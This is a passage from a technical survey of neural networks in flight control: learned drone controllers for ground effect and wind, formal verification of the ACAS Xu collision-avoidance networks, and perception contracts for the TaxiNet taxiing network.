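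In a harder test, the drone flew an ellipse close to a table, partly above it and partly beyond its edge, with one lap every ten seconds. For this test, the team collected new data around the table and trained a new network that also received the drone's horizontal position. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres with this network. But the network had in effect learned where the table stood, and would presumably have predicted the wrong force if someone had moved the table.

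The main baseline could not compensate for a steady unknown force. The usual remedy is an integral term, which adds up past errors and corrects for them. Shi and colleagues tried one and found that its performance depended heavily on how strong they made it. Part of Neural-Lander's advantage therefore came from compensating for the force at all, rather than from using a network to do it. The group compared its next controller with stronger baselines.

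### Wind: a fixed network and twelve coefficients

Wind adds a difficulty that ground effect doesn't have. Two drones at the same height, speed and attitude experience different forces in different winds, and Neural-Lander has no input for the wind. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) split the estimate of the force into two factors:

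f = φ(x) a

The network φ takes the drone's state x (velocity, attitude and motor commands) and outputs four numbers. Each of the three components of the force is a weighted sum of those four numbers, so a has 12 coefficients. The network's weights stay fixed in flight, while the coefficients change 50 times a second to suit the wind.

For example, suppose that φ outputs a single number, which is 2 in the drone's current motion, and that the measured force is 3 newtons. The coefficient must then be 1.5. When the drone turns and φ drops to 1, the estimate immediately becomes 1.5 newtons, before the drone has drifted off course. A method that tracks only the latest measured force would still use 3 newtons and would need time to correct it.

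The drone collected training data in front of a wall of 1,296 fans, flying for two minutes in each of six steady wind conditions, from still air to 6.1 metres per second. These 12 minutes of flight gave 36,000 data points, and training took five minutes on a desktop computer. The network has about 7,000 weights, a small fraction of PilotNet's.

At each training step, the program used least squares to find the best coefficients for one batch of data from a single wind, then adjusted the network φ so that those coefficients also fitted a second batch from the same wind. A drone leans into the wind, so its pitch indicates how hard the wind is blowing. The network could therefore have learned a separate rule for each wind and chosen between them by pitch, which would have led it to use the wrong rule whenever the drone leaned for another reason. To prevent this, the team trained a second network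 to identify the wind from φ's output, and penalised φ whenever the wind was easy to identify.

In flight, an update rule changes the coefficients if the predicted force differs from the measured one or if the drone is off its path, and it also pulls them gently back towards zero. O'Connell and colleagues compared the result with three conventional methods on a figure-of-eight course:

- a nonlinear tracking controller with an integral term, which builds up its correction slowly from past errors;
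- L1 adaptive control, which quickly estimates the disturbing force and passes the estimate through a filter to remove noise;
- INDI (incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion), which infers the missing force from the latest measured acceleration and adjusts the command accordingly.

On average, Neural-Fly's tracking error was 66% lower than the nonlinear controller's, 42% lower than L1's and 35% lower than INDI's. The table gives the mean errors in centimetres. The "no network" row is for Neural-Fly's update rule with a constant in place of φ.

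| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly, no network | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Without the network, the update rule cuts the nonlinear controller's error by about half on average. Adding the network removes about a third of the remaining error. Neural-Fly's lead over INDI shrinks as the steady wind gets stronger, from 54% in still air to 14%, or 1.4 centimetres, at 12.1 metres per second, which is twice the strongest wind in the training data.

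The controller still had a lower error than all three conventional methods in every wind when O'Connell and colleagues trained φ on recordings from a different drone, which weighed about half as much. In a wind of 3.1 metres per second, Neural-Fly flew a drone 85 centimetres wide through gates 110 centimetres wide.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Neural-Fly also has a stability theorem. The position error converges exponentially to a limit that grows with the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce, the noise in the measured force, and the size and rate of change of the coefficients. The theorem holds even if φ outputs only zeros, so a useless network doesn't make the drone unstable in theory. O'Connell and colleagues also prove that some network and some set of coefficients can approximate any sufficiently smooth force as closely as desired, but this doesn't establish that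 a network with four outputs, trained on 12 minutes of data, comes close.

Tests outside the training conditions have had mixed results. *Tilt-Rotor Quadcopter with Learned Residual Control and Mode-Dependent State Estimation* (2026) adds a bounded network correction to an unchanged conventional controller. The correction reduced the error by 43.9% in a wind of 1.5 metres per second and by 47.9% at 3.9, above the training maximum of 3.0. But these tests were simulated, with constant wind, and only one went beyond the training range. The training data also came from flights without the correction, so they had no examples of the states the drone reaches when the correction is active. NVIDIA's small robot had a similar gap in its data when it drifted off its path.

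Xie, Shi and colleagues (2023) report a failure on real hardware in *Hierarchical Meta-learning-based Adaptive Controller*. They attached a plate to a 41-gram drone to catch the air from three box fans, trained Neural-Fly with that plate, and then swapped it for a different one. Neural-Fly's error rose by about 30% on a figure-of-eight path, and the drone crashed on a wave-shaped one. A limit on the error doesn't rule out a crash if that limit is larger than the drone's distance from the floor, and a theorem about the force the controller commands is of little use if the motors can't deliver that force.

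The conventional controllers did worse in the same tests. Both a standard PID controller (which reacts to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change) and INDI crashed on the wave-shaped path with the original plate. Xie and colleagues' controller completed that path with both plates by adding a second network for disturbances that nobody can measure during training, such as gusts and errors in the drone's model. Its average error was 26% below Neural-Fly's.

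### Older networks that helped a conventional controller

Engineers have been adding neural networks to flight controllers since the 1990s. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes indirect from direct control. In indirect control, a network estimates unknown terms in the equations and a conventional law calculates the command. In direct control, the network's output forms all or part of the command. Neural-Lander and Neural-Fly use indirect control. Some later networks for drone racing command the motors without a conventional controller.

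NASA and Boeing tried both kinds on a modified F-15 fighter between 1999 and 2009. NASA's *Flight Test of an Intelligent Flight-Control System* describes a network that supplied a control law with the aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which measure how strongly the aircraft responds to changes in its motion and to movements of its control surfaces. From 2003 the network updated these derivatives in flight, but according to Emami and colleagues, the flight controls never made full use of them.

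The direct version flew from 2006 to 2008, using a network that learned during flight and adjusted the commands. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe a test that simulated a stabilator (a movable tail surface) frozen in place. Emami and colleagues call the programme's results mixed. The network improved pitch control under simulated structural damage. With failed control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections made worse. Later refinements helped, and NASA then began a new project that focused more on verifying such controllers.

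Most of these earlier adaptive networks had only one or two layers and started without training. O'Connell and colleagues trained a deeper network beforehand and let only 12 coefficients change in flight. They argued that adjusting the whole network would be too slow for the control loop and could produce unpredictable outputs. In *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees*, He, Choudhary and Shi (2024) consider a fixed network with adjustable coefficients too restrictive, and instead adapt every layer in flight with their own stability guarantee. Shi was also a lead author of Neural-Fly. In strong, changing wind, their drone performed 19–39% better than the classic and learned controllers they compared it with.

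Another reason to keep the learned part small is that it reduces computation. *Flatness-Preserving Residual Learning for Real-Time Tight Quadrotor Formation Flight* (2026) considers drones that fly close enough to disturb each other's air, and builds known physics into the form of the learned force. On the same hardware, the resulting controller tracked its path as well as one that used a more flexible network and repeated optimisation, and it needed a twentieth of the computing.

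### An observer that corrects the network

In *Neural-ESO* (July 2026), Zhang, Suganda and colleagues criticised controllers like Neural-Lander for relying on the network once it is in use. They argue that guarantees for learned components are still hard to obtain, that the controllers can become unstable in conditions unlike the training data, and that nothing ensures stability while training is incomplete. Neural-Lander has a proof, but it assumes that the network's error is bounded, so it doesn't address their concern about unfamiliar conditions.

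To fix this, they add an extended state observer (ESO), a standard tool that needs no training data. The observer runs a model of the drone alongside the real flight and compares the predicted position with the measured one. If the drone is higher than predicted, some unknown force must be pushing it up, and the observer raises its estimate of that force until the two positions agree. It can estimate any slowly changing force, but only after the drone has begun to deviate.

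In Neural-ESO, the network predicts the force of the air, and the observer estimates the difference between the real force and that prediction. Suppose the air pushes up with 1 newton and the network predicts 0.8. The observer then only has to estimate the remaining 0.2. If the drone moves to where the real force is 0.5 and the network still predicts 0.8, the observer's estimate settles at −0.3, and the sum of the two is correct again. The network's training labels also come from an observer, because measured acceleration is noisy.

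The stability proof assumes a bounded planned path and limits on how fast the true force and the control command can change, but not that the network is accurate. The observer can follow the force the network misses if that force doesn't change too quickly, and spectral normalisation limits how quickly the network's prediction can change. Tracking errors also alter the network's input, and so the force the observer must follow. The feedback must be strong enough to outweigh this effect, which is proportional to the network's Lipschitz limit. The limit on how fast the true force can change is still an assumption about the air, but it is easier to defend than one about the network's error in conditions where nobody has tested it.

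Zhang and colleagues trained the network on landings over flat ground, then tested it in the same setting, beside a slope, and in fast flight near the floor. The table gives the height errors in centimetres. PD is a simple controller that reacts to the error and its rate of change, and "PD + network" is their version of Neural-Lander.

| Controller | Flat landing | Landing beside a slope | Fast flight near the floor |
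|---|---|---|---|
| PD | 10.95 | not reported | 4.08 |
| PD + network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| PD + observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Neural-ESO | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

On the familiar landing, the combination was clearly the most accurate. In both unfamiliar settings, however, adding the network to the observer more than doubled the average error. In fast flight, Neural-ESO did no better than the PD controller, and the network without an observer did worse. The observer kept the drone flying despite the network's bad predictions, but it couldn't cancel them quickly enough for the network to be useful. The size of the difference beside the slope is uncertain, because each landing test had only five trials and the results there varied widely.

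The Lipschitz limit controls much of this trade-off. The results above use a limit of 1. With a limit of 0.5, the error beside the slope fell to 0.63 centimetres, about the same as for the observer alone, while the error on flat ground rose from 0.37 to 0.71. A limit of 2 made both errors worse, and a limit of 0.2 constrained the network too much for it to learn the ground effect properly.

Because the drone stayed in the air, the team could also record 30 seconds of fast flight in the new conditions. They retrained the network on this data, using the sum of the network's and the observer's estimates as labels. With the retrained network, the error on the same manoeuvre fell from 4.09 to 0.89 centimetres, less than half the error with the observer alone.

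## Aircraft collision avoidance: small networks checked by proof

If a neural network is small enough, engineers can sometimes prove that its output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given range. Much of the research on such proofs has used the same set of networks, built as an early prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

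### From a two-gigabyte table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to a new generation of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, list the seven quantities it works from:

- the distance to the other aircraft, or "intruder";
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading;
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own;
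- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed;
- the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically;
- the previous advisory.

The system can issue five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. It scores each advisory and issues the one with the lowest score.

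The designers calculated the scores in advance, weighing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored them in a table. Such a table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 values for each of the two speeds, the distance and the two angles, it would have 3.2 million combinations. Nine values for the time, five previous advisories and five scores per entry would bring the total to 720 million numbers, or almost 3 gigabytes at four bytes each. The real table needed over 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about whether certified avionics hardware could hold it.

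A neural network can replace the table because every entry is a training example with an exact label. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes a network that needed only 2.4 megabytes. In simulated encounters, it did better than the table on all three probability measures, including the probability of a near mid-air collision, but it took 50 times as long to run. It may have done better because its scores change smoothly, whereas the table uses the nearest stored entry.

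To save time, the developers replaced a single larger network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of previous advisory and time to loss of vertical separation. Only one runs at a time. Each has five inputs, 300 neurons in six hidden layers and about 13,000 weights, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

These networks are very narrow by two of the three measures of scope, because they have few inputs and an engineer can compare their scores with the table's. Their authority, the third measure, is wide because they choose the turn. The comparison tests a network only at the table's entries, so it could miss a wrong advisory between two of them.

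### Two neurons, four cases

Formal verification closes such gaps with a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A tiny network, based on an example by Katz and colleagues, shows how this works. It has one input x and two neurons of the common ReLU type. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive number unchanged, in which case it is "on", and replaces a negative number with zero, in which case it is "off". One neuron receives x, the other receives −x, and the output is their sum:

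y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. We can't try every x, but the formula becomes linear once we know which of the two neurons are on, so we can prove the bound by checking the four possible combinations. If only the x neuron is on, x is positive and y = x, which is at most 1. If only the −x neuron is on, x is negative and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both can be on, or both off, only at x = 0, where y is 0.

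Each additional neuron can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can't occur, but a verifier has to determine which ones. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

### How Reluplex avoids most of the splits

Katz and colleagues based their verifier, Reluplex, on the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts with a guess and repairs the violated conditions one by one. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, its values before and after the ReLU step, and temporarily allows the second to differ from the ReLU of the first.

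For example, Reluplex can check whether the tiny network can output at least 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at zero, then raises the output to 0.5. The neurons must now add up to 0.5, so it sets the x neuron's "after" value to 0.5. That neuron's "before" value is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which makes x equal to 0.5. The other neuron then has −0.5 before the ReLU step and 0 after it. All the values are now consistent, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and Reluplex found it without considering any on and off cases separately.

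Reluplex splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case for a neuron only after it has repaired that neuron five times. It also tracks the range of each value. If a neuron's value before activation must lie between 0.2 and 3, the neuron is always on and needs no split. In the ACAS Xu networks, after splits on about 10% of the neurons, these ranges often determined whether each remaining neuron was on or off.

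To prove a property, an engineer uses Reluplex to search for an input that violates it. If no such input exists, the property holds. Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on eight simple problems, with a limit of four hours. The best of the existing solvers solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

### Ten properties

The team then tested ten properties that an engineer might want the real system to have. The times are totals for all the networks on which Reluplex returned an answer.

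| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
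| 4. No "clear of conflict" if the intruder is close, straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. "Strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. "Clear of conflict" if the intruder is sufficiently far away | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. No strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. After "weak left" with a large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
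| 9. "Strong left" for a nearby intruder, even after "weak right" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. "Clear of conflict" for a far-away intruder | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 proved the property being tested, 36 found a violation and five timed out. The completed checks took about ten days of computing.

The two failures had different causes. For property 8, the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the remedy was to retrain the network. The networks did violate property 2, but the property didn't quite describe what the engineers wanted, and the team decided that the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn advisory, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even if the intruder is far away.

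Property 3, which sounds like the most important one for safety, covers an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away (roughly 500 metres), within 3.5 degrees of straight ahead and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with both aircraft moving at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they close the distance in less than a second, during which even a strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees. The proof rules out an absurd advisory, but whether the aircraft miss each other depends on what the networks advised much earlier.

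Katz and colleagues also measured how much the inputs could change before the advisory did. For one sample input, proving that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advisory took 6 seconds, and proving it for changes of up to 0.1 took 4 hours. Proofs generally take longer when they cover a larger range of inputs.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have become much faster since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the annual competition between them. It still includes the ACAS Xu properties, now as 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. The main track had 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. It calculates bounds for whole layers of neurons on a graphics processor and splits the problem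 where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108, was largely written by an AI programming tool that its developers used for two months.

Faster tools aren't always correct. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and its developers acknowledged that its proofs were therefore not strictly guaranteed. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid example of the violation. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would suit aircraft certification better.

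The largest network in the competition, an image network, has 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. But the properties checked for image networks usually cover only slight changes to one picture. Property 6 of ACAS Xu covers intruders from 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, at any speed up to 1,200 feet per second. Because an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning, an engineer can describe a whole class of encounters in a line or two and have the network checked for all of them.

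The number of weights is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. One set of problems in the competition comes from Relusplitter, a program that makes a network harder to verify without changing its outputs. It does this by making more neurons switch between on and off within the range of inputs. Developers who want a checkable network therefore have a reason to train it so that fewer neurons switch, as well as to keep it small.

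### Proving that the aircraft stay apart

None of the ten properties establishes that ACAS Xu keeps aircraft apart, because each concerns only one run of one network. In flight, the system runs every second, and as the aircraft turns, the new geometry changes the next advisory. A proof of safety has to follow this closed loop through the whole encounter.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted this for the system's full range of speeds. They made the task as easy for the networks as they could by assuming that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. They defined a collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

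One verification method rounds the positions, speeds and headings before they reach the networks. This leaves a finite number of inputs, so a computer can run the networks on each one instead of analysing their neurons. To avoid trying every encounter, the search starts from collisions and works backwards one second at a time. At each step, it finds the earlier states in which the networks would have issued an advisory that led to the current one. If the search reaches a state where the intruder is still outside the system's range of 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres), it has found a complete path to a collision. If every backward path ends before reaching such a state, the rounded system is safe.

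Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check. The search usually found a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft is slow and the intruder fast. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but this is too late. In another, the intruder approaches from behind. The aircraft is already moving out of the intruder's path, but the system turns it back. A third collision is probably related to how the networks receive the intruder's direction. They get it as an angle between −180 and +180 degrees, so when the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, the number jumps from one end of the range to the other. At that moment, a few seconds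 before the collision, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right. The fault here may lie as much in the interface as in the network.

Bak and Tran don't report running the original table on the same encounters, so it isn't clear how many of the collisions come from replacing the table with networks. The late turn in the first example looks more like a limit of the whole design than a result of that replacement.

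Simulations alone would have been misleading. In 1.5 million random encounters at constant altitude, about 17 ended in a collision. Even after 150 million encounters, the fastest aircraft to collide was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. Simulations are also often used to compare the number of collisions with and without the system, but a system that reduces the total can still cause some collisions that wouldn't have happened otherwise, as in the approach from behind.

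The method did produce one proof that the rounded system is safe, under the same assumptions, if the aircraft flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. Just below this range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a collision. The proof checks for collisions only once a second, so it doesn't strictly rule out a collision between checks. Two fast aircraft can close by 2,000 feet in that time.

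Its guarantee covers the networks only with rounding, which an engineer could build into the aircraft. The system would then behave like a large table again, without needing the memory to store one.

Earlier analyses of the closed loop covered much less. One examined Horizontal CAS, a simpler system with smaller networks, and assumed a single fixed speed for each aircraft. According to Bak and Tran, that analysis took 227 processor-hours, though it could allow for sensor errors and pilots who respond slowly. Others covered the full set of ACAS Xu networks, but only for small groups of starting positions.

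### Checking the network against a safe envelope

Another disadvantage of following the closed loop is that many methods can do it only for a limited time, while a cruise control has to be safe no matter how long the trip is. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid this limit by starting from a control envelope, a rule that states which actions are safe in each situation and lets the controller choose among them. A proof, written in a logic designed for software that controls physical systems, shows that any controller that always stays inside the envelope will never reach an unsafe state. The engineer then only has to show that the network stays inside the envelope, which requires reasoning about only a single run of the network.

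For example, suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 14 metres per second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller makes one decision per second. It needs 14² / (2 × 5) = 19.6 metres to stop closing. Coasting for a second would leave 26 metres, which is enough, so the envelope allows it. If the gap were 30 metres, coasting would leave only 16, so the envelope would forbid it. A network may pick any allowed action, for example to save energy or make the ride more comfortable, and the verifier has to check that the network never picks a forbidden one.

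The condition contains the square of the speed, but most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a program that breaks the condition into linear pieces, passes these to an ordinary verifier, and uses exact algebra where the approximation isn't good enough. They applied it to cruise control, steering, and networks for a vertical version of airborne collision avoidance. For the vertical system, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios. In the others, they listed all the regions where the network leaves the envelope. Engineers could use this list to retrain the network or to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

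The formula for the envelope can also serve as a runtime monitor, a simple program that checks each action while the system runs. If a proof shows in advance that the network stays within the envelope, the monitor never needs to intervene. Both methods require finding an envelope and proving it safe for a realistic model of the physics. Control theory already has one for following a car or avoiding an aircraft, but a street with pedestrians and parked vans would be much harder to describe.

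Other researchers combine the network and a model of the physics into one larger network, then verify the larger network. Ladner and colleagues include a set of these verification problems in the competition, covering control tasks with two to six state variables, such as position and speed.

### A network from raw LiDAR to steering

For comparison, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to verify an end-to-end network that steered a small racing car through a hallway with right-angled turns. The network took raw LiDAR data, normally 1,081 distances per scan, and produced a steering angle. The throttle stayed constant, for a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second. The team trained its networks by trial and error in simulation, rewarding every step without a crash and penalising sharp steering.

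The property to be verified was that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip in the middle of the hallway, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one turn. To check this, the verifier needed a model of the car's motion and a formula for the distance each LiDAR ray would measure from any position.

The verifier, which the team had developed, couldn't handle a full scan, so the team trained networks on 21, 41 or 61 rays. The verifier succeeded with seven of the 12 networks that used 21 rays. It nearly finished one of the two 41-ray networks, for which the starting strip was divided into 100 slices. The slices took over three hours each on average, and two didn't finish within a day. The verifier failed with both 61-ray networks, so the limit was about 40 rays, or 4% of a scan.

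About 90% of the verification time went into the model of the car and its LiDAR, and the rest into analysing the networks, which had only two hidden layers. Near a corner, a ray may hit one wall or another depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. In the worst case, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the number of rays. Verifiers for networks have improved a great deal since 2019, but a faster one would save only a small part of the total time.

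Ivanov and colleagues drove the real car ten times with each of the 12 networks that used 21 rays. With the hallway's reflective surfaces covered, about 90% of the runs were safe. They concluded that verification correlated with safe driving when the model was accurate. Their table doesn't clearly support this, because the verified networks completed 64 of 70 runs safely and the others 45 of 50. With the reflective surfaces uncovered, some rays bounced away, producing readings as if there were no wall. One verified network crashed in all ten of these runs and another in eight.

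How hard a network was to verify was more informative. The verifier could handle five networks in slices half a centimetre wide, and each of these completed nine of its ten runs in the unmodified hallway. The two verified networks that crashed so often had needed much thinner slices, because small differences in starting position changed their paths a lot. However, the same training method produced all five better networks, so it may explain both why they were easier to verify and why they performed better.

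ACAS Xu's networks avoid the LiDAR problem because other equipment first converts the sensor signals into a distance, two angles and two speeds. That makes proofs about the networks feasible, but errors in the other equipment must be checked separately. An analysis can allow for sensor errors if someone can establish a limit on their size. The racing car's sensor errors could be large, because a reflective surface could make a nearby wall invisible to its LiDAR.

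## Aircraft taxiing: a camera network with no complete specification

Camera images are much harder to describe than the five inputs of a collision-avoidance network, even if the network that processes them has just as narrow a job. Much of the research on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes TaxiNet, a network that takes a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels and outputs the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error, the angle in degrees between its nose and the centreline. A conventional controller uses these two numbers to steer. On 11,108 test images, TaxiNet's average error was 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

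Both outputs have a clear meaning, because someone could check them with a tape measure and a compass. The network has a large effect on the controller's actions, because in this design the controller has no other information about where the aircraft is. The network takes 216,000 numbers as input.

The team's industrial partner set two requirements for the whole system. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, which is the distance to the taxiway's edge. Its heading error must stay within 35 degrees, because a larger error would be hard to correct by manoeuvring.

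### Nobody can define the valid images

A requirement for the network alone might be that for every image taken 3 metres left of the centreline, the position output is between 2 and 4 metres left. To prove this, a verifier needs a formula for that set of images. As Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, put it, someone would have to define "all images in pixel space that look like a runway". (Sydney Katz, who led this work at Stanford, is not the Katz of Reluplex.)

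Their network has the same job as TaxiNet but takes a greyscale image of only 8 by 16 pixels. With 256 shades per pixel, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, nearly all of them meaningless noise. Those that show a runway include scenes with wet tarmac, low sun, skid marks or worn paint, and no known formula separates the runway images from the rest.

Verification researchers have often settled for proving that the output stays about the same when the pixels of one real image change slightly. This covers camera noise, but a cloud passing in front of the sun changes almost every pixel by more than that. Proofs over images also take a lot of computation. Verifying even the small ACAS Xu networks with Reluplex took days.

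### A contract for the steering

Another option is to describe the network's errors instead of its images. A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees. The contract for the steering controller and the aircraft can be that the aircraft stays on the taxiway if the network's estimates stay close enough to the truth.

Katz and colleagues give equations for a small Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second, which are simple enough to derive such a contract:

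rate of change of p = v sin θ

rate of change of θ = (v / L) tan φ

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

Here p is the distance from the centreline in metres, θ is the heading error and φ is the steering angle. The speed v is 5 metres per second, and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 metres. The hats mark the network's estimates, and the steering law takes its angles in degrees.

Suppose the estimated position is always 3 metres too far left and the estimated heading is correct. The controller steers right until the estimated position is on the centreline, so the aircraft settles 3 metres to the right of it. A constant position error of E metres therefore moves the aircraft E metres off the centreline.

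An error that changes over time could move the aircraft further by pushing it one way and then the other, so that each swing is larger than the last. This steering law strongly damps such swings. For small angles and continuous steering, the equations reduce to a damped oscillator with a damping ratio of 0.87. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and points along it, no sequence of errors up to E can move it more than 1.01 E away.

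Heading estimates can be wrong too. One degree of heading error changes the steering as much as 0.44 / 0.74, or about 0.6 metres, of position error. The contract is then:

- **Assumption:** the position error in metres plus 0.6 times the heading estimate's error in degrees never exceeds 7.5.
- **Guarantee:** the aircraft stays within 7.6 metres of the centreline, and its heading stays within about 18 degrees.

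If Boeing's network were steering this Cessna, its average errors would give 1.2 + 0.6 × 7.9, or about 5.9. That is below 7.5, but the contract limits the largest error, and an average of 5.9 leaves little room for images on which the network's errors are larger than average.

Engineers can prove the guarantee with established methods because it follows from the equations, but they can't prove the assumption in the same way. Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, point out that a perception contract compares the network's output with the true position, which isn't one of the network's inputs. A verifier for networks works only with inputs and outputs, so it can't make this comparison. Engineers have to support the assumption with labelled images.

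A contract can also help set the operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a method in which engineers start with a wide range of conditions and test whether a contract fits the data and keeps the system safe. If it fails either test, they narrow the range and try again. Researchers have used this method to find lighting conditions and sun angles that are safe for automated landing.

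### Replacing the camera and the network with error rates

A worst-case limit is little use if a few bad images exceed it. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead calculated how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, given how often TaxiNet makes each kind of error. They divided positions into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and headings into three (straight, left and right). For each true class, a confusion matrix counts how many images the network put in each class.

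For example, of the 7,035 test images that showed a straight heading, TaxiNet put 67.5% in the correct class, 30.4% in the left class and 2.1% in the right class. Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network in their model with random draws that have these probabilities. A probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the exact probability of an event in such a model, could analyse 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second. The size of TaxiNet doesn't affect the calculation, because the model includes only its error rates.

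The published code is short enough that one failure can be traced by hand. The aircraft starts on the centreline with a straight heading. The controller turns right with a probability of 27%, mostly because the network has classified the straight heading as left. The aircraft is now right of the centreline and heading right, so the controller should turn left, but with a probability of 20% the estimates make it go straight on. This takes the aircraft to the far right, where the probability of going straight on again is 17%. If it does, it leaves the taxiway. The probability of this whole sequence is 0.9%, and leaving on the left within three steps adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

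The calculation is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is not a forecast for a real aircraft, because the model has only five positions and one wrong turn moves the aircraft all the way from one to the next. TaxiNet confused left and right positions in only eight of the 11,108 images, but it classified 11% of right headings as left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain why the network does worse on right headings.

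They also added a check on the network itself, using rules extracted from earlier tests about which internal values tend to accompany large errors. If an image triggers a rule, the system discards it and takes another, and stops trying after ten failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed, and the network's heading was correct on 76% of those, compared with 70% without the check. In the example above, the check lowers the probability of leaving the taxiway on the right in three steps from 0.9% to 0.4%.

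The error rates are estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but they couldn't get beyond four steps within a two-hour limit. Their model also assigns zero probability to any error that never occurred in the data. For example, none of the 398 images from the far left led to an estimate on the right, but a true error rate of up to about 0.75% would still be consistent with that result at 95% confidence.

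### When one error leads to the next

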